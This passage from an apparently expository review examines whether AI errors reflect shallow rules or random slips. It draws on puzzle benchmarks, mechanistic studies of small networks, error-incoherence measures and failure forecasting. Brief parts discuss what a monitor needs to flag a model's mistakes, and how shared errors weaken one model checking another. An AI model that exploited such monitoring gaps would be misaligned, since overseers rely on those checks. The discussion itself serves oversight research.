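Lawsen later described the reply as something of a joke and acknowledged mistakes in it, but the second objection is right. The first explains only the failures on the largest towers, because accuracy had already collapsed at sizes where the full list of moves would have fitted. The third shows that a model can state the method, which is different from carrying out thousands of steps by hand.

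A second reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025), reran two of the puzzles. When the test included only river crossings that could be solved, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs, so the collapse reported on that puzzle was an error in the test. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was at least partly real, because models still failed at around eight discs even when the researchers split the task into smaller stages.

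A real collapse in accuracy does not necessarily show that the model lacks the rule. Suppose a model knows the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi but makes a random error on one move in a thousand. It would complete 8 discs (255 moves) about 77% of the time, 10 discs (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and 12 discs (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time, even though its accuracy on single moves stays at 99.9%. The failure rate is predictable from the size of the puzzle, but the errors are not repeatable, because they occur in different places on each run. A missing rule would produce the same wrong move each time. The total score does not distinguish random errors from a missing rule. Golikov and colleagues raise a related problem, that failure on a test that makes the task harder may reflect the model's capacity rather than its robustness.

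Their own benchmark includes a test that keeps the difficulty fixed. They asked models to solve several unaltered, unrelated problems in one answer and scored only the last. All the open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion weights, became less accurate on the last problem as the sequence grew, while the leading commercial models declined less. Since the last problem was no harder, the long stretch of earlier work must have caused the decline. This effect could explain some of the collapse on long puzzles, though nobody has shown that it does.

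### Environments with no familiar version

All these tests alter or extend problems that were probably in the models' training data. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, by contrast, uses new game-like environments without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the environments. If language models only match new problems to old ones, they should fail on these environments.

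Leading models scored very low on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark at first, but scores rose within months. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation put the best score by a leading model at 0.50% around the benchmark's release in March. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, the latter in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The September figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the benchmark's games, and the foundation treats it as the fair comparison with other models.

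Within six months, it was clear that the March result was not a ceiling for this kind of system. A ceiling would have looked well supported in March, since the task was new, people found it manageable and every model failed. This is a good reason to distrust ceilings inferred from one generation of models' low scores.

The rise is weaker evidence about *how* the models now succeed. Developers may have trained their models on similar games since March, which would make the environments less unfamiliar, and a different kind of shift might lower the score again. The score also depends on the harness. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. The network was the same, so most of the remaining failures on the standard harness can't come simply from a rule that its weights lack.

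A score also doesn't show the pattern of a model's errors. Suppose two models each solve 63% of a set of games. One always fails the same 37 games in every 100, much as the breed-blind classifier always fails on belted cattle. The other, like the noisy classifier, has the same chance of success on every game. With three attempts per game, the first model would still solve 63% of the games, while the second would solve about 95% at least once. KataGo shows that a program can play at a superhuman level and still have the first kind of failure, which an average score would not reveal. To find out which kind a model has, researchers would need its results on each game over several runs, along with other models' results.

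## Studies of the mechanisms inside networks

Even a complete record of a network's errors may not show which rule it uses, because different rules can produce the same errors. Researchers can sometimes identify the rule by examining the network's weights and internal activity and then changing parts of it. If they remove the part that supposedly carries out a rule, the network should lose exactly the abilities the rule explains. This works best on small networks with simple tasks.

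### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the new pairs rose to nearly 100%.

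They then worked out how the network adds $a$ and $b$:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle. For $a$, it stores the cosine and sine of the angle $2\pi k a/113$, where the whole number $k$ is a frequency.
2. It combines the two positions using the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$ and its counterpart for sines. This gives the position of $a+b$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is highest when $c$ is correct.
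4. It does this at five frequencies and adds up the scores.

With equal weights for the five frequencies, the total is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k \in \{14,\,35,\,41,\,42,\,52\}} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

At any single frequency, some wrong answer scores within 0.002 of the right one, so a little noise could make the network choose the wrong answer. Adding the scores from five frequencies widens the gap. The right answer then scores 5, and the best wrong answers, which are 16 too high or too low, score about 2.6. An answer that is off by one scores about −2, so noise should make this network miss by 16 more often than by one. This prediction is calculated from the published frequencies rather than measured, but it shows how a correct general procedure can have a regular pattern of likely errors.

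The evidence for the procedure is unusually strong. Of the 512 neurons in the network's main processing layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas didn't change the network's accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform considerably worse, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance.

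The training history matters even more for the argument about errors. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 it built the general procedure, but its error on new pairs hardly changed. Those errors disappeared only when weight decay, which keeps weights small, removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the leftover memorisation as noise that hampered the general procedure. Someone testing the network just before this cleanup would have found it accurate on the training pairs but unreliable on new ones, and would probably have concluded that it had only memorised. But the general procedure was already largely in place, and more training on the same data fixed the errors.

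The new pairs differed only slightly from the training pairs, though. They combined numbers that had already appeared in other training pairs, and the network can't take a number above 112 as input. Its near-perfect score doesn't show how it would perform under a real distribution shift or an attack.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. For modular multiplication, an analysis like that of Nanda and colleagues found nearly every frequency in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis. When the modulus is prime, all numbers except zero are powers of a single base, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and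 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When the paper measured frequencies in the exponents instead of the numbers themselves, it found only a few. Researchers can therefore mistake a simple algorithm for a collection of special cases if they look for the wrong kind of structure.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Language models that answer ordinary arithmetic problems seem to work quite differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four such models, with 6 to 70 billion weights, and reported similar results for all of them. The models had to answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps.

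The researchers used *activation patching* to find the parts responsible. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced one component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model's answer moved from 158 towards 38, that component mattered. In Llama3-8B, a few components copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and neurons in the middle and later layers then produce the answer. The parts they identified account for about 96% of the model's performance on these prompts, and only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers are needed.

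Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every answer in that range. Others, for example, respond when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such patterns and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

Crude rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours numbers from 140 to 160. Only 158 satisfies all three. The model can therefore reach the answer without memorising it or having any single neuron compute the subtraction.

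Two experiments tested whether the model depends on these rules. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced it less on other prompts. Switching off neurons for several patterns that fit the same prompt did much more damage than switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

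This mechanism comes close to what the shallow-rule view describes, but it doesn't make the errors easy to predict. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, slightly more neurons were associated with the wrong ones, so a shortage of applicable rules doesn't explain the errors, but those neurons gave the correct answer somewhat less total support. Someone who knew every rule would still have to add up the rules' contributions to each sum, which is close to running the model. The three surface rules that McCoy and colleagues tested with HANS were much more useful for prediction, because each would fail on a clearly defined set of sentences.

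It is also unclear how the mechanism behaves on unfamiliar inputs, because the study used only numbers that each model represents as a single token (up to 1,000 for Llama3-8B). A neuron that promotes answers from 150 to 180 can't help with a seven-digit sum, so the model would need other neurons or another method. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. This may be too pessimistic for models that write out their working, which the study didn't examine, because they can break a long sum into small ones.

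"Heuristics" is also partly a human label, because the researchers chose the categories themselves, which they acknowledge could bias the results. They also note earlier work that found periodic features in language models trained further on addition, and regard these as one part of the bag of heuristics. Whether a number is even, or which digit it ends in, is also a periodic feature. The contrast with the modular-addition network is real, but it may be less sharp than the words "algorithm" and "heuristics" suggest.

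### Two taxi models that fail in the same way

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, such as "north, east, east". Each sequence began with the starting point and destination, and the models learned to predict the next turn. One model was trained on the shortest routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides, and another on random walks through the streets. For both models, nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, meaning that a street led that way. The model trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route on 97% of new trips.

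Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picked a column at random and ignored the board would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore forced the models to take detours by sometimes replacing the proposed turn with another legal one chosen at random. The table shows how often the complete route was still valid.

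| Share of turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

When Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, they got streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that even the better model was very far from having recovered the street map.

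Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same random-walk model and came to a different conclusion. They averaged its internal activity at each intersection to get a characteristic direction for that intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. To test whether the model used this information, they edited its activity so that it represented a different intersection, one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the correct turn from the new intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of trials when the edit used directions for random intersections. In another test, they recovered the next intersection for 89.2% of the legal combinations of intersection and turn that they tried.

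The random-walk model therefore represents the street map well but sometimes gets the taxi's position wrong. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping directions, and this superposition also makes some networks vulnerable to attack. When the signal for the true position weakens and noise grows, the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. Many of these errors still produce legal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

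These errors can be predicted without looking inside the network, because the signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and still has at least 20 to go. Such positions made up 0.1% of positions on rides like those in training, but 5.4% in Beckmann and colleagues' version of the map test.

Strengthening the correct position signal after each turn raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in a severe detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. These gains support the diagnosis, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. The method also isn't a practical repair, because it requires knowing the taxi's true position. The paper is a recent preprint, so its interpretation needs independent checks.

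The model trained on shortest routes had a poor map. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of its intersections as reliably, and recovered the next intersection for only 23.5% of the combinations. Both models make illegal turns under detours, so their failures look similar from outside, but inferring a shallow rule from these patterned errors is correct only for the model trained on shortest routes. The difference was partly visible in the robustness scores, since the model with the better map withstood far more detours. Beckmann and colleagues found that the training data mattered most, which suggests that the worst failures come from training on shortest routes, not from a limit on transformers.

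### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained the model to predict the positions of planets in many simulated solar systems, and its predictions were accurate even for systems absent from its training data.

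Next they trained it a little further on a small set of examples, each giving the force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The model's predictions were poor, although a model that already represented the masses and distances in a usable form should have learned the formula quickly. When the researchers searched for an equation to describe the predictions, they found a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

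Their general test measures how a model extends a few examples. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers gave each position an arbitrary label and trained the model on a few labelled sequences. They then checked whether it gave the same label to other sequences that led to the same position, and different labels to sequences that led to different positions. The models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, even when the boards differed.

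This supports the claim that accurate prediction doesn't require the deeper law. But the orbit model's rule is shallow only for some purposes. Kepler's ellipses also work for new solar systems but don't describe the forces, so a model could predict orbits robustly and still fail completely at predicting forces. The test also measures a model's behavior after further training, and that behavior may not use everything the model represents. The taxi study is a reason for caution here, because the random-walk model groups intersections by their legal turns and also has a good map.

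*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that gravitational forces failed to emerge even in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, for unclear reasons. More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem, but a different training method or way of presenting the data might.

### Mistakes that show up before the answer

If a network represents its next steps internally, an observer might be able to spot a mistake before the network makes it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* with a small model trained from scratch on computer-generated word problems. The problems described how quantities, such as the numbers of backpacks in different classrooms, depended on one another. The training solutions computed only the quantities needed for the answer.

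The model solved about 99% of new problems of familiar length. It also solved most problems longer than any in its training, though its accuracy fell to about 80% on the hardest. Since the solution patterns far outnumbered the model's weights, it can't have memorised them all.

Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read facts from the model's internal activity. Before the model wrote the first word of a solution, a probe could usually identify which quantities the solution would need. In the tests where some solutions included unnecessary steps, the probe was right about 90% to 99% of the time across all quantities, but only 17% to 49% of the time on the unnecessary quantities that the model went on to compute. For most of these steps, then, the model's activity already indicated that the quantity was necessary before the model wrote anything.

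An unnecessary step doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. For wrong answers, the probes read the activity just before each step. At the first wrong step, they often indicated that a quantity was ready to compute when it wasn't. The internal state already contains such mistakes, so random word choice alone doesn't explain them.

This is useful evidence about what causes mistakes, but it is less useful for a monitor. The probe shows that the model is about to compute a quantity, but to flag this as a mistake, a monitor also needs information showing that the quantity is unnecessary or can't be computed yet. That information is automatically available for computer-generated problems, but may not be for others. Ye and colleagues also started from mistakes that had already occurred, so their result doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise on correct solutions. The result is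 consistent with the model using a fairly general procedure that sometimes goes wrong at the planning stage, which is hard to describe as shallow pattern matching.

### The same sensitivity with different causes

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tested existing language models on school word problems altered in ways that should not matter. They used 677 pairs, each consisting of a problem from the GSM8K collection and a version with either the characters' names or the format of a number changed, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The table shows how often a model solved the original problem but not the altered one.

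| Model | All changes | Names | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates leave out the problems that a model got wrong at first and right after the change, so they don't measure the net loss of accuracy. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$, whatever the wording, it will be right on the first version and wrong on the second with probability $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 25%. Chance could therefore account for all the name flips in Llama and Qwen, but not for the flips after a change of number format. Some of those may be scoring errors, since a strict scorer might reject a correct solution if the model copied "5 dollars" into its final answer.

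Han and colleagues then looked for the cause in 60 flipped answers per model. They ran each model on the altered problem but, one layer at a time, patched in its activity from the original problem at the places where the wording differed. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. The damage seems to pass through a few places in Llama and to spread more widely in the other two. The three models are about the same size and fail on the same kinds of change, so models with the same weakness may not share the mechanism behind it.

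Knowing where the damage occurred helped only a little with repairs. The best method, which nudged the model's activity in a fixed direction, corrected 12.2% of Llama's flipped answers and 5.2% of Mistral's. The best result for Qwen was 7.2%. As with the taxi model, the successful patches used outside information. Here it came from a run on the original wording, which an engineer with only the altered problem wouldn't have.

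### From small models to large ones

Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks. Even in small networks, a mechanism found in one may not be present in another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that different training settings produced different circuits for the same addition task. A bigger network also isn't always more reliable. Among the taxi models, a random-walk model with much narrower layers scored 77.5% in the severe detour test, compared with 63.1% for the large one. Their maps were about equally good, but the narrower model lost track of its position less often.

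The studies of language models examine systems closer to those people use, but they cover narrow tasks. Nikankin and colleagues included a model with 70 billion weights but tested it only on sums it had to answer immediately. Han and colleagues studied models with 7 or 8 billion weights and didn't test whether the same kinds of failure persist in larger ones.

Even a small network can show that patterned errors don't always come from a shallow rule. The random-walk taxi model is one example, as are the models that Stevinson and colleagues built. But researchers can't estimate how often patterned errors do come from a shallow rule using a handful of small models chosen because their mechanisms could be analyzed. That frequency depends on which mechanisms are common in the networks people use.

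## Measurements of how predictable failures are

Several research groups have directly measured how regular errors are in widely used models, mostly language models. They asked models the same questions many times, tried to predict individual failures, and compared the mistakes of different models.

### Errors that recur from run to run

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose a fixed model misses exactly the same 40% of questions on every run, while an erratic model has a 40% chance of missing each question. Both score about 60% on a single run of a test.

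Statisticians describe the difference by splitting error into bias and variance. Let $s$ be the model's score on a question, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\bar{s}$ be its average score on that question over many runs. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(1-s)^2\right]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-\bar{s})^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(s-\bar{s})^2\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

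The fixed model's average score on a question it misses is 0, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0. The erratic model averages 0.6 on every question, so its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

| Average over all questions | Fixed model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Squared bias | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.24 |
| Variance as a share of error | 0 | 0.6 |

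*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) calls the last row *error incoherence*. It is the sum of the variance over all questions, divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the model's errors are the same on every run, and a value of 1 means they are all inconsistent.

Error incoherence can rise as a model becomes more accurate. If a model misses every question with the same probability $q$, its squared bias is $q^2$ and its variance is $q(1-q)$, so its error incoherence is $1-q$. Cutting its random errors from 40% to 5% therefore raises its incoherence from 0.6 to 0.95. Bias in this sense also doesn't always mean a fixed wrong answer. At the 40% error rate, two fifths of the model's error counts as bias, even though it doesn't consistently miss any question and a majority vote over 101 runs would be right on about 98% of them.

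### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were leading reasoning models in summer 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about the models' attitudes to safety. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 answers per question. They applied the squared-error formula to the software repairs, based on which tests the code passed, and a related formula based on probabilities to the multiple-choice questions.

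The researchers sorted the questions by how much reasoning the models wrote, or by how many actions they took, and found that error incoherence rose with length in every setting. The models also reasoned for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To separate the two, the researchers compared answers to the *same* question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer answers had substantially higher error incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

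This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors, because a model may write more on runs where it has started to go wrong. When the researchers used a setting provided by developers to make the models reason more, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused incoherence, incoherence should have risen.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on the easiest MMLU questions, but less consistent errors on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The team also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as the transformers got larger, but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

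The result on length matters most for the pessimistic argument, because a smaller share of the error repeats on long tasks. This fits the suggestion that some failures on long puzzles come from random slips that build up over thousands of steps. An observer can still predict such failures to some extent, by expecting trouble on any task that needs very long reasoning.

Some of the measured variance is also a failure of robustness. For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of worked examples before each question and sampled three answers with each set. If a model always failed with one set and always succeeded with another, its errors would be repeatable for a given prompt, but the measure would count the difference as variance. High error incoherence can therefore indicate that irrelevant context affects the answer.

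Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts. For the erratic model above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and leave the squared bias at 0.16. Averaging would not help the fixed model. The researchers point out that averaging is often impractical for a model that acts in the world, because the model can't undo its first attempt and try again.

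### Objections to the incoherence measure

The paper drew heavy criticism, partly because it used its results to argue that future AI systems are more likely to cause accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Several of the objections are to the measure itself, so they apply wherever it is used.

The measure is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on how much error there is. A nearly perfect model counts as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors are random. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed about the broken program and replied that the measure is meant to describe what sort of errors remain, separately from how many there are. That is a reasonable purpose, but a rise in error incoherence doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse.

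Critics also objected to the word "incoherence", which suggests a lack of stable purpose. The experiments measured only whether a model makes the same errors when it repeats a task. The team accepted that the word had caused confusion and revised its summary to refer to incoherence in errors. Critics also pointed out that good players of some games deliberately vary their moves to be unpredictable, and the measure would treat this skill as noise. This objection matters less for these experiments, because nearly all the tasks had a fixed correct result.

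The finding about length is not trivial, although one critic thought so because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are variance. More mistakes don't automatically raise variance's share of the error. A model that misses every question with probability 0.8 has an error incoherence of only 0.2 under the squared-error formula, compared with 0.6 for the erratic model. The models could have failed consistently on the questions that needed long reasoning, but in the experiments they tended not to.

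The dispute over model size is harder to settle. Critics said that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were as consistent as those of smaller models, or more so. Sohl-Dickstein answered that greater intelligence was linked to less consistency in two of the three main comparisons, and that the third was mixed. But only the mixed comparison measures language models. The other two are a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence, and the artificial imitation task. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent, which seems right.

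### Forecasting failures from the question

People aren't good at forecasting which questions a language model will get wrong. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reviews several attempts to measure this. In an online challenge that the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini set up in 2024, people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance. Vafa and colleagues found in a 2024 study that people who had seen some of a model's answers tended to overestimate how well it would do on other questions, especially with larger models and high stakes.

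*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) reports the best-known result of this kind. People's predictions of when models would fail became less reliable as the models became more capable. Success on a difficult question didn't guarantee success on an easy one in the same field, so users couldn't rely on a model even for easy questions. The study shows that errors can become rarer and harder to anticipate at the same time, though its models are now several generations old and the result may not hold for current ones.

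An *assessor* is a model that predicts whether another model will succeed, and it may find patterns that people miss. Researchers train it on questions the other model got right and wrong, and it then estimates the chance of success on a new question. PredictaBoard does not allow an assessor to use the other model's answer, so the assessor can reject a question before the other model answers it.

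Pacchiardi and colleagues collected the results of 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each model, they trained simple classifiers, called assessors, to predict which questions it would answer correctly. They used four ways of converting questions into numbers and three types of classifier, which gave 492 pairs of a language model and an assessor. They measured how well each assessor told successes from failures by its AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

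Most assessors did little better than guessing, and some did slightly worse. Only a few pairs reached an AUC near 0.7. The researchers then tested the same assessors, without retraining them, on 5,761 questions from another collection, BIG-Bench Hard. The forecasts were less useful there, and the best pairs on the first collection were not the best on the second.

An AUC of 0.7 is less useful than it might seem. Suppose a language model gets 75% of questions right, as the best one in PredictaBoard did, and a user gives it only the questions with the highest forecasts of success. The table shows what share of the questions the user could still give the model, assuming the forecasts for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width.

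| Highest error rate the user accepts | With an assessor whose AUC is 0.7 | With perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 94% |
| 10% | 24% | 83% |
| 5% | 3% | 79% |

These figures are calculated for illustration, but the actual results followed the same pattern. The best pairs could keep a large share of questions when users tolerated a 20% error rate, but far fewer at 10% or 5%. A weak forecast allows modest improvements, but not the low error rates that dangerous uses require.

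The errors may still have a pattern that these assessors missed, because the assessors were deliberately simple baselines. They received only a numerical summary of each question's text, which may have reflected the question's topic much better than its difficulty. The benchmark also permits assessors to use the language model's internal activity while it reads the question, but the baselines didn't. In other work that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite, language models trained to predict their own success did fairly well on familiar tasks but struggled with new ones.

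### Forecasts based on what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead described each question by what it requires, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scoring guides, each for one type of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding what other people believe. A question scores 0 if it makes no demand of that type, and the guides describe levels up to 5 and beyond. A language model applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which produced nearly 290,000 scores.

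The researchers tested 15 language models on these questions and estimated each model's ability on the same 18 scales. In their simplest example, which uses four scales, a model with abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a question with demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability is only 2. In practice, they trained an assessor on the demand scores, and the assessor can learn how the demands combine.

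According to Zhou and colleagues, these assessors predicted success on individual questions better than assessors that used numerical summaries of the text or a language model fine-tuned for the purpose. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks absent from the assessor's training data. This matters for the engineering view, which depends on forecasts that carry over to new data. The failures in PredictaBoard may have been more regular than its baseline assessors could detect. But the two projects share several authors, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

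A forecast of this kind is weak evidence about whether a model uses a surface rule, because a model that has learned the right method but can apply it only up to some level of difficulty will also fail on harder questions. For example, one of the 18 scales, volume, is higher for questions that combine many easy tasks, such as ten additions. As with the Tower of Hanoi, random errors make failure more likely as the question gets longer, even if the model uses the correct rule at every step.

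McCoy and colleagues, by contrast, used HANS to predict failure from the overlap of words between two sentences, which shouldn't affect the right answer. One scale in *General Scales*, atypicality, might play a similar role. It measures how unusual a question is, because a model may answer common questions from memory. If two questions were otherwise equally demanding and models failed mainly on the unusual one, this would support the shallow-rule view.

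Zhou and colleagues say that atypicality, volume and "unguessability" (how hard it is to get the answer by chance) together explain an important part of how predictable success is. Of the three, only atypicality is relevant to surface rules. Unguessability matters because a multiple-choice question is easier than an open one for any model that sometimes guesses.

### When different models make the same mistakes

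If different models fail on the same questions, one model's record can help predict another's errors. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhou and colleagues in which small language models predicted where larger ones would succeed on certain tasks, nearly halving both errors and the computation used. A user could run the small model first and avoid sending the larger one questions it would likely get wrong.

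*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reported that better models seem to share more of their errors. Hägele and colleagues cite it together with *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). As the second title suggests, shared errors are a problem for anyone who uses one language model to check another, because the checker will approve wrong answers that it would also have given.

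Adversarial examples that transfer between image networks suggest a common cause, as do errors that independently trained language models share, and this seems to support the shallow-rule view. But a flawed test can also make models' errors look alike. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 4% of the questions. Every model that gives the true answer to those questions will be marked wrong, and all of them will appear to make the same error. If a model answers all of those questions correctly, they account for a tenth of its apparent errors when it scores 60% and half when it scores 92%. Two models could therefore seem to err more alike as they improved, even if their real errors were independent.

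Errors in answer keys are common enough to affect measurements of predictability. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer service test, because earlier researchers had found mistakes in them. Nearly every model scored better on their measure of predictability on the remaining tasks. They explain that a model that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if an error in the key causes its solution to be marked wrong.

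Difficult questions can also make models' errors overlap. Weak models fail for many different reasons, often on questions that other weak models answer correctly. As models improve, more of their remaining errors are on questions that are hard for every model, so the errors overlap more. To isolate the overlap caused by shared surface rules, researchers would have to correct the answer keys, compare questions of equal difficulty, and check whether the models choose the same wrong answer. Choosing the same wrong answer out of several is stronger evidence of a shared rule than failing the same question.

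Even a good measurement of overlap doesn't show how dangerous the overlap is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found this in 2026 for language models acting as judges. An average over all questions can hide strong agreement on the few where a misleading cue affects every judge.

In customer service tests that Rabanser and colleagues reported in 2026, the most common violation for every model was getting an amount of money wrong, for example by refunding too much. Models from different companies therefore share a kind of error, although this doesn't show that they fail on the same customers' requests. The shared error gives engineers a reason to check every payment with ordinary software.

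### Predictability and robustness in the same systems

All these studies measure how regular errors are, but the pessimistic argument is about what regular errors imply for robustness. Testing that argument requires measuring both regularity and robustness in the same systems. Rabanser and colleagues come closest to doing this, with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

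They tested the models as *agents*, which use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve finding information, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The corrected part of τ-bench has 26 tasks in which an agent changes bookings or issues refunds for simulated customers. Each agent attempted each task five times, with random word choice switched off where the developer allowed it.

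To measure repeatability, the researchers calculated the share $p$ of successful attempts on each task and averaged $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks. The fixed model from the earlier example would score 1, because $p$ is always 0 or 1. The erratic model would score 0.04 with unlimited attempts, but about 0.23 with five, because five attempts often give a lopsided result by luck. The real agents' consistency was low overall, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

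To measure predictability, they asked each agent after a task to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. This differs from an assessor's forecast, which comes from outside and before the attempt. The ratings can be good in two ways:

- *Calibration* is good if the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence.
- *Discrimination* is good if the agent reports more confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. The measure is the AUC again.

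An agent can be calibrated without being able to tell its successes from its failures, and vice versa. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify which 30% it failed.

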